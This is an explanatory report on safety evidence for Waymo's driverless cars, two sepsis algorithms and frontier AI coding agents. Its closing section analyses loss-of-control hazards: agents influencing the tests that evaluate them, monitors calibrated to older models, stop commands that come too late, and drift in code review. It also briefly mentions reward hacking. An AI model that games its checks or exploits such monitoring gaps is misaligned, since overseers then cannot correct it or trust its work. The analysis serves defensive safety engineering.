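Company authorship is harder to deal with, because Waymo's researchers chose the outcomes, did the analysis and supplied the mileage. However, the crash reports are compulsory and anyone can download the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles, also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need the company's mileage because it compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. Its results fit the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found in intersection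 and single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall. An independent team should repeat the full analysis, although only a very large error could reverse a reduction of this size.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In human driving, fewer serious injuries usually mean fewer deaths, but software could fail in unusual ways that are rare and fatal. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have had.

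### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. The recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

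The violations continued after the fix. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had counted 23 violations and the Atlanta district nine by late January 2026. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while students were travelling to and from school. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

One of the incidents involved a human error. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

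In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete, but the agency has not published the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, although that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

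Federal investigators are also looking into a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child near her elementary school and caused minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver in its model would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars should behave near schools at drop-off time. If the model assumes that the human driver was also travelling at 17 mph before braking, it cannot show whether that speed was too fast.

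The cars in a fleet can also fail at the same time. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo cars stopped and blocked other traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Cars with the same software are likely to react alike to such an event, whereas human drivers react in different ways. If a stopped car delayed an ambulance, crash statistics would not show the harm.

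### A low crash rate and a broken rule

Crash statistics could not have revealed the school-bus problem, because none of the reported violations involved a collision. The hazard is a car passing the bus, and the loss occurs only if a child steps out at that moment. Austin and Atlanta had documented 32 violations by late January without an injury. By the 3/*p* rule, this rules out only an injury risk above about 9% per violation.

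Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters each week and do better than human drivers. He may be right, since human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally, but he gave no violation rate for either group in those statements. The success rate would also look better if encounters included driving past buses with their lights off, which is easy.

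The violations are more direct evidence against another part of Waymo's safety case. The twelve release criteria include compliance with traffic rules, so good crash statistics should not have been enough for release. Waymo may never have turned the school-bus rule into an adequate requirement. Its tests may have lacked some of the situations, which would fit with its December meeting with the Austin district to discuss collecting data on different light patterns. Or its target may have allowed a small share of failures. Each of these problems would need a different fix, and outsiders cannot tell which occurred without the targets and test results. The public reports also do not establish whether a learned component was at fault.

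The violations after the fix are more worrying than the earlier ones because Waymo by then knew about the hazard and had a way to control it. Favarò and colleagues list limits on the operational domain and partial suspension of service among the ways to manage risk, and the school districts had asked for a suspension at certain hours. Waymo could argue that its passengers would then have travelled with human drivers, who injure more people. But that would benefit passengers and other road users by putting children at bus stops at risk, and those children did not choose to take part. Pausing near bus routes for a few hours a day would also have removed relatively few miles of driving. Waymo should have paused there until it had evidence that the fix worked.

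On 12 January the car had stopped and asked for help, so better perception alone would not have prevented the violation. Waiting for remote staff could have helped in the Cruise accident, but in Austin the remote assistant made the situation worse. A hazard analysis should treat the assistant as another part of the system that can fail, and cover the consequences of a wrong answer. For example, the car could be required not to pass a suspected school bus unless the assistant's answer and the car's own sensors both indicate that the signals are off. TÜV SÜD had audited the remote assistance programme shortly before, but an audit of practices does not measure how often assistants give wrong answers.

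The low crash rate remains good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the same cities, but it is not evidence that they obey the rule against passing stopped school buses, which protects children. To provide that evidence, Waymo could publish how many stopped school buses with active signals its cars encounter, and how many they pass illegally, before and after each relevant software release.

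## Two sepsis algorithms in hospitals

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors have to recognise it early, then keep the patient's blood pressure high enough to supply the organs. Machine-learning software exists for both tasks. The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends drug doses, and its developers analysed its hazards while it was still a prototype. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when outside researchers published a large validation study in 2021.

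Errors are harder to count for sepsis algorithms than for Waymo's cars. A crash is easy to recognise, but many sepsis patients die despite good treatment, and experts disagree about which patients have sepsis.

### A treatment policy with no answer key

Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body and damages organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke.

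Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published in 2018, used reinforcement learning to choose the doses. The system did not experiment on patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, in four steps:

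1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assign each block to one of 750 states, each a group of similar patient conditions.
2. Estimate from the records how each of 25 dose combinations moves patients from one state to another.
3. Reward survival for 90 days and penalise death.
4. Work out which combination gives the best expected result in each state.

The resulting *policy* is a table with one recommended dose combination per state. Doctors could read all 750 entries, which nobody can usefully do with a neural network's weights. But unlike the ACAS Xu researchers, they have no correct table to compare it with.

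Medicine has not yet established the best way to give fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), lists what remains unknown after decades of research, including how much fluid a patient needs, when to start vasopressors and which blood pressure to aim for. Trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and treatments that improve short-term readings sometimes worsen survival. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, reports that trials still do not favour either generous or restrictive early fluids.

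Developers can't just test a policy on patients, so they estimate its value from old records. The usual method gives weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. In a critique, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving any drug often scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this comparison counts only the healthiest patients, those who needed no drugs, and that their own policy recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. The reply explains the odd result, but it also shows that the method can mislead badly when the matching patients are unusual. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5% of the recorded decisions matched the AI Clinician's recommendation, so the estimate there depends on few patients.

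### Four unsafe scenarios

Doctors can agree that some doses are dangerous even when they cannot define the best dose. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, to the AI Clinician. They worked with expert clinicians to define four scenarios that cover giving too much or too little of each drug. Blood pressures are mean arterial pressures in millimetres of mercury.

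| Unsafe scenario | Records with the patient at risk | Share in which doctors made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| A. Pressure below 55, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| B. Pressure above 95, maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. Pressure of 55 or less and signs of low blood volume, no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D. Pressure of 75 or more and signs of fluid overload, maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

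The AI Clinician chose the unsafe option less often than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D. In C, the difference was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision fitted one of the scenarios. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Across 984,269 records, the doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%), the original policy recommended 20,079, and the retrained policy recommended 18,929.

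The retrained policy therefore recommended 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors made, but only about 6% fewer than the original policy. The penalty discourages unsafe doses but doesn't forbid them. If survival and death still counted for +100 and −100 points, a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, so the policy will still recommend an unsafe dose when it predicts a benefit larger than that. The coarse states may also have limited the improvement. If a state includes patients with pressures of 54 and 60, the policy has to recommend the same doses for both, although scenario A applies to only one.

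Retraining also lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new reward includes the penalties. The doctors' treatment decisions had an estimated value of 0. On the scale that Komorowski and colleagues used in 2018, 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survived and 0 that about half died, but mortality in their data was 22.5%. These values are not credible forecasts of survival, so they give little support to the claim that retraining made the system safer without making it less effective.

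### What a short list of prohibited acts can assure

A list like this gives testers specific scenarios to check. As well as a penalty, the developers could add a conventional filter that withholds any recommendation matching a scenario. Reviewers could verify the filter line by line, and it would guarantee that the four acts never appear on the screen, as long as the readings are correct. When the filter withheld a recommendation, the doctor would choose the dose without advice, which is a workable fallback for a system that only recommends.

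But the prohibited acts are sometimes justified. Doctors made the choice in scenario A more than half the time, typically for patients who were otherwise less ill, and they may have had good reasons. The data probably still included some patients near the end of life. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage. A strict filter would block advice that suits such patients, and the counts of unsafe decisions include an unknown number of sound ones.

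The list also omits many hazards. Festor and colleagues mention one, giving fluids rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes another that no rule based on the records could catch. Patients lose fluid in ways the electronic record does not capture, so the software may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is waterlogged. The four scenarios cover only extreme doses, while most of the medical disagreement is about moderate ones.

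The test was also open-loop, like property 3 of ACAS Xu. It checked single recommendations for patients in conditions that the doctors' treatment had produced. If the patients had received the AI Clinician's doses from the start, they would have reached other conditions, and nobody knows how often the policy would have made an unsafe choice in those conditions.

The remaining protection is the doctor. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The researchers wrote the "AI" advice and made a third of it unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones. When the advice was unsafe,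 they looked longer at the recommendation, but not at its explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor.

These doctors did much better than the flight crews and the safety driver in earlier cases, but they had no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme. Unsafe advice would also be much rarer in practice. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would overrule about 17 safe recommendations for each unsafe one, and might start to see overruling as routine instead of as a sign of danger.

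Telling doctors what to avoid may not help them choose well either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care doctors difficult cases and advice from a different model. An expert panel had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| Advice shown | Doctors' decisions rated optimal | If doctors had always followed the advice |
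|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | — |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation did significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Doctors often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it. When given the list, they avoided the treatments on it even when one of them was good. This suggests that a hazard analysis should cover how advice is presented as well as whether it is correct. The result with the list is not evidence against the four scenarios, because the list came from the model's predictions rather than from experts.

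### AMLAS-RL

The original AMLAS suits supervised learning, in which each training example has a correct answer. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning policies as AMLAS-RL. A single action often can't be called safe or unsafe by itself, so the safety requirements cover sequences of actions and are largely the same as those for the whole system. The data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and independent verification instead of fixed data sets. Developers also have to record the reward function and look for *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. After deployment, they log the sequence of events that led to each failure.

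The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. It reached the goal in 60.2% of 1,000 internal trials, which passes, although the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. It averaged about 16 steps in unsafe zones, but an average does not show how many missions exceeded 20. A separate team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23 steps, so the vehicle failed and the developers had to return to the planning stage.

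The paper's formal properties also illustrate why specifications need checking. The paper uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the properties swap them, so the first property, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is almost certainly a slip, since the reported results use the intended meaning.

AMLAS-RL depends heavily on simulation, and the vehicle's simulator reproduces its world perfectly. Sepsis researchers have no comparable simulator. A verification team can hold back some patient records, but these show only what happened after the doses that doctors gave. Festor and colleagues also left AMLAS's data management and field testing for other work, so their study supplies only part of a safety case. They describe it as necessary but not sufficient.

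### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a fairly simple statistical formula that calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

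They measured *discrimination*, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
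| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 6,971 alerts, or one in 38, were for the patients an early warning could have helped most, those with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap between the two discrimination figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore defined onset by clinical criteria and excluded scores from after that point. A later Michigan study used only data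 from before any test or treatment. The model then did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Michigan was also only one hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external results for the first version have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. This range is a safety problem because a hospital could not tell from Epic's figures where in it its own result would fall.

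### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that combines many decision trees and that each hospital system can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Discrimination was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients, so the 2021 figures no longer describe the current product. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model, while 95 were using the new one.

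The new model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases.

The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour, until a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients whose sepsis began before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

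Doctors in the study saw the new model's alerts, which may have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version without showing doctors its alerts at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Discrimination was 0.89 by the usual research definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, an early sign of suspicion. The new model is clearly better, but some of its measured performance still depends on scores from after doctors began to suspect sepsis.

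### Duties of manufacturers and hospitals

The Michigan validation came after deployment because no one had to do it earlier. England divides the responsibility between manufacturers of health software, under the standard DCB0129, and the organisations that deploy it, under DCB0160. Each must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also write a clinical safety case report and keep a *hazard log* that lists each hazard with its causes, controls and remaining risk.

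One hazard of a sepsis alert is that nurses may stop responding if most alerts are false. The manufacturer can log the false-alarm rate at different thresholds, but only the hospital knows how many nurses are on duty at night. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends that the manufacturer and hospital agree on who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. It also warns that a high accuracy figure may not show how well a model performs on rare conditions.

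The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their effect on benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Such a plan could suit a sepsis model that every hospital tunes locally, but US law does not treat all decision-support software as a medical device. Wong and colleagues (2026) also recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients, but the plan binds the manufacturer and does not oblige hospitals to do this.

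The EU's AI Act classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and design for human oversight, and hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Those safety rules continue to apply in the meantime.

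### Who bears the losses from a threshold

When a hospital sets an alert threshold, it trades missed sepsis cases against false alarms. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold score of 9 would have flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Over the 168 days of the study, that comes to roughly 4,800 correct alerts, 1,000 missed cases and 37,000 false alarms, or about 220 false alarms a day across the nine hospitals. Assuming each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff would spend 37 hours a day on them.

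| Who is affected | If the threshold is too low | If the threshold is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | Staff overlook a real alert among the false ones | No warning, and possibly later treatment |
| Patients without sepsis | Unnecessary tests and antibiotics, less attention from busy staff | Little direct loss |
| Doctors and nurses | Interruptions and alert fatigue | More cases to find without help |
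| Hospital managers | Cost of staff time | Worse results on official sepsis measures |

Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so patients with sepsis have by far the most to lose. But they are a small minority, and they can't take part in the decision because nobody knows yet who they will be. Managers can see staff costs every month, while a death that an earlier alert might have prevented is hard to identify even afterwards.

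The choice of definition also affects whose losses the hospital counts. The research definition found 5,832 cases of sepsis, while the one based on Medicare's quality measure found 2,366. A manager using the second definition would therefore miss at least 3,466 of the cases found with the first. The research definition also misses patients, because it requires doctors to have taken a sample and prescribed antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as healthy, and any alert the model raised for that patient counts as a false alarm. To find such patients, a hospital would have to ask doctors to review a random sample of records, including those of patients who died without a diagnosis of sepsis.

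## Hazard analysis of a frontier AI developer, starting from its stakeholders

Each of the sepsis models did one job, so a hospital could compare its output with what happened to patients. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build *frontier AI models*, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Nobody can list everything these models will do. The companies also use them internally as *coding agents*, which write software, run commands and propose changes to the company's *codebase*, its shared store of programs. Some of those programs may train, test or monitor AI models, so a harmful change could weaken the controls meant to catch later harmful changes.

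Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined this arrangement with three methods from safety engineering. They define *loss of control* as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. They had no inside access to a company, so they constructed a generic developer from published safety policies, risk reports, descriptions of monitoring, and laws. Their results therefore show what the methods can find, but not what is wrong at any particular company.

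The generic developer monitors its agents, restricts what at least some of them can access, and normally has staff review code before it enters the codebase. The analysis covers what could still go wrong despite these precautions.

### Accidents as failures of control

The main method, STPA, is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed in the early 2000s. An accident model is a theory of why accidents happen, and it influences where engineers look for causes. If they think of an accident as a chain of failures, they look for the part that broke. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control of something in the system, even if every part worked as designed. MCAS fits this description because the software followed its rules while acting on a false reading.

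According to Google, whose reliability engineers have adopted STAMP, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process behaves, and feedback about its current state. A thermostat has a target temperature, a boiler it can switch on, a built-in assumption that the boiler warms the house, and a thermometer. If someone hangs the thermometer next to the oven, the house gets cold even though no part has failed.

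In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose the method for AI mainly because it treats safety problems as losses of control. They leave open whether it could be applied to AI systems far more capable than today's.

Carlucci and colleagues also considered older methods, but set aside FMEA and fault trees because these trace accidents to failures of individual parts, and HAZOP because it assumes a well-defined process. This is a little unfair to fault trees, which can include a design decision or a distracted operator as a branch if someone thinks of it. Their case against calculating probabilities is stronger, because there is no accepted way to break a loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to provide the estimates.

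### Stakeholders and what each can lose

STPA begins with the people who have something to lose. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe a simple routine for this. The team lists the stakeholders, including those affected only indirectly, writes down what each one values, and turns each value into a loss. Only then does it decide which losses to pursue. For the coding agents, the result might look like this. (The table is an illustration, apart from the last column, which compares it with the losses that Carlucci and colleagues chose.)

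| Stakeholder | What they value | What they can lose | Covered by the paper's losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and shareholders | Income, trade secrets, good name | All three, and legal standing | Yes |
| Engineers who use the agents | Code they understand and can correct | Control of the codebase | Yes |
| Safety and security staff | Timely information about the agents | The ability to intervene | Partly |
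| Customers | Products that work and protect their data | Money, privacy, sometimes safety | Only through the developer's own losses |
| Other organisations online | Intact computer systems | Data or services, if an agent damages them | Only through the developer's own losses |
| The public | Safety, and a say in risks that others take | Livelihoods or lives in a severe loss of control | Only through the developer's own losses |

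Carlucci and colleagues count only the developer and its executives as stakeholders. They list six losses: loss of intellectual property (L-1), the integrity of ethical standards and safety policies (L-2), reputation (L-3), revenue or shareholder value (L-4), legal compliance (L-5), and human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase (L-6). They focus on L-1 and L-6.

### From losses to hazards and constraints

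The paper then identifies eight hazards that could lead to these losses. They include agents with more permissions than their task needs (H-1), agents that work faster than people can detect and stop a problem (H-6), and agents that influence the tests meant to evaluate them (H-7).

Hazard H-4 is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Suppose staff tested a monitor on a model that worked for ten minutes at a time, and the company then switches to a model that works all day. The old test results are now weak evidence of what the monitor will catch, even though nothing has broken and nobody has been harmed. This mismatch can last for months, so staff have much more time to notice it than they would have to notice an accident in progress.

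The analysts then turn each hazard into constraints, which state what the system must do about it. H-4 has three:

- **SC-4a, prevention:** the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy.
- **SC-4b, correction:** if they do not, the system must detect the mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.
- **SC-4c, recovery:** if losses have occurred, the system must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the harm. The model may not resume until the developer has validated the safeguards against its demonstrated capability.

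These constraints aren't yet testable safety requirements, because nobody has a common scale for comparing safeguards with capabilities. A developer could test something narrower. For example, before a new model gets access to the codebase, staff could plant known problems in its work and require the monitor to catch a stated share of them. This would test the monitor only on the kinds of problem that staff thought to plant.

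### The control structure and its unsafe commands

The analysts now draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who can command whom and what feedback comes back. Carlucci and colleagues use three controllers above the codebase:

- Safety and security staff can stop an agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model.
- Software engineers can give an agent instructions, change its permissions or stop it.
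- The agent can write code and run commands. It controls the codebase, while people control it.

This gives seven control actions, counting the two stop commands separately. For each, the analysts ask whether it could create a hazard by being absent, given, mistimed, or held for the wrong length of time. They found 22 unsafe control actions. The safety staff's stop command accounts for three:

| How the command can be unsafe | Situation | Linked hazards |
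|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is producing harmful output | H-1, H-2, H-3, H-8 |
| Given | The agent is working normally | H-4, H-5 |
| Given too late | The agent has already produced harmful output | H-1, H-2, H-4 |
| Wrong duration | None listed | None |

The late command is the paper's main example for H-4. If staff can stop an agent only after it has done the damage, the safeguard is too slow for the model.

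The links in the last column need checking. The paper connects H-4 to a late command but not to one that never comes, which would be worse. It also doesn't connect the late command to H-6, the hazard about agents outpacing people. These are probably oversights, but a missing link could make a requirement look less important than it is.

The control structure has a larger gap. SC-4b depends on upgrading safeguards, but none of the seven actions does this. An engineer can reduce an agent's permissions, but that covers only part of the constraint. There is also no action for approving a new model for internal use, although H-4 may well begin with such an approval. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept the structure small, and a company that repeated the analysis would need to add the people who make these decisions.

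### Why a stop command could come too late

The last step of STPA is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. These explanations, called *loss scenarios*, fall into four classes. The scenarios for the late stop command could be as follows.

| Where the problem lies | Scenario | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision | Staff recognise the danger, but company procedure delays the command | The person on duty may stop an agent without further approval |
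| The feedback | The warning waits in a queue or gets lost among routine alerts | Staff see serious alerts within a set time |
| The path of the command | The command has to pass through another team | Safety staff can stop agents directly |
| The controlled process | The agent stops, but automated systems have already used its code | New code waits before other systems can use it |

The requirements are illustrative. The paper links the third scenario only to a command that never arrives, but the scenario also fits here because it describes a delay that another team introduces.

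In these scenarios, H-4 can arise without any part breaking or anyone changing the safeguards. At the generic developer, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, so the longer the session, the longer its early actions go without human review. The first action of a two-minute task is about half an hour old when it is reviewed, but if a new model works for eight hours at a stretch, its first action is about eight and a half hours old. Automated checks can block some actions sooner.

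### STECA: reading policies for missing controllers

STPA needs a control structure to analyse. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming described in a 2015 MIT thesis, works earlier, when engineers have only a general description of how people will operate the system. AI developers do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the developers' policies and reports, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the EU's rules.

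For every control action in these sources, they recorded who performs it, what it acts on, and what feedback that person or program receives. They then checked whether each loop was complete, whether someone held each responsibility, and whether the controllers were coordinated. If the sources did not name a controller or feedback channel, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts. They listed any requirement that this evidence could not settle as something the developer should disclose.

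They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in 21 control relationships. The sources describe technical controls such as monitoring and code review in some detail, and the questions there are mostly about quantity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The sources give much less detail about governance. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
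- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting use of a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53 requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders have good reason to expect a named owner for them. The sources also describe four technical controls, including access control and the list of permitted commands, but not who writes the policies that these controls enforce. A reviewer may correctly approve each code change while nobody checks the combined effect of many small changes to permissions.

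The finding most relevant to H-4 is that an executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before the full audit is complete, but according to Carlucci and colleagues, the sources name nobody with the matching authority to narrow deployment. SC-4b requires somebody to restrict a model when the safeguards fall behind. The sources also do not specify what feedback the officer receives after authorising use.

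The finding is somewhat too broad as stated. In the paper's own list of control relationships, the same safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. But nobody is explicitly assigned to pull back a model already in use when confidence in it drops. This is still a serious gap, because staff should not have to work out who is in charge during an emergency.

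Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in published documents may not exist inside the company. Their method could also have hidden some gaps, because the generic developer combines several companies' documents, and a controller named by one company can fill a gap in another's policy. An analysis of a single company's documents could find more than 50 gaps.

### FRAM: drift in ordinary work

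Even a complete control structure can weaken in use. Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to look for accidents that arise when ordinary variations in work combine. They divide the work into functions and describe each by up to six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They then trace how the output of one function affects the others, and ask what happens when several functions are at the least strict end of their acceptable range at once.

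Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. Four are daily work: developing software with an agent, generating the code, integrating it, and monitoring the agent. The other two are providing the infrastructure and setting the policies. The policies shape all four kinds of daily work, so changing them can weaken several controls at once.

In the pattern called correlated drift, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster. Suppose three independent checks each miss one harmful change in ten, so all three miss one in 1,000. If each check loosens until it misses two in ten, all three miss eight in 1,000. The people responsible for each check see its misses double, while the whole system's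 misses increase eightfold. Even more harmful changes get through if the checks tend to miss the same ones. Uber's protections weakened similarly before the Tempe crash, through a series of decisions that each had a reason.

H-4 also arises suddenly when the company replaces the model but the monitoring is still calibrated to the previous one. A developer can schedule tests around a replacement, but it will notice gradual drift only if it keeps measuring.

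The two remaining patterns concern the independence of code review. Over time, the agent's own code and tests become the standard staff use to judge its later work. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, which makes them more likely to confirm the explanation than to judge the code for themselves.

FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work should be done. The four patterns are therefore plausible hypotheses. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover a model that deliberately works against its controls. This is a major omission for a study of loss of control, although none of the four patterns depends on such a model.

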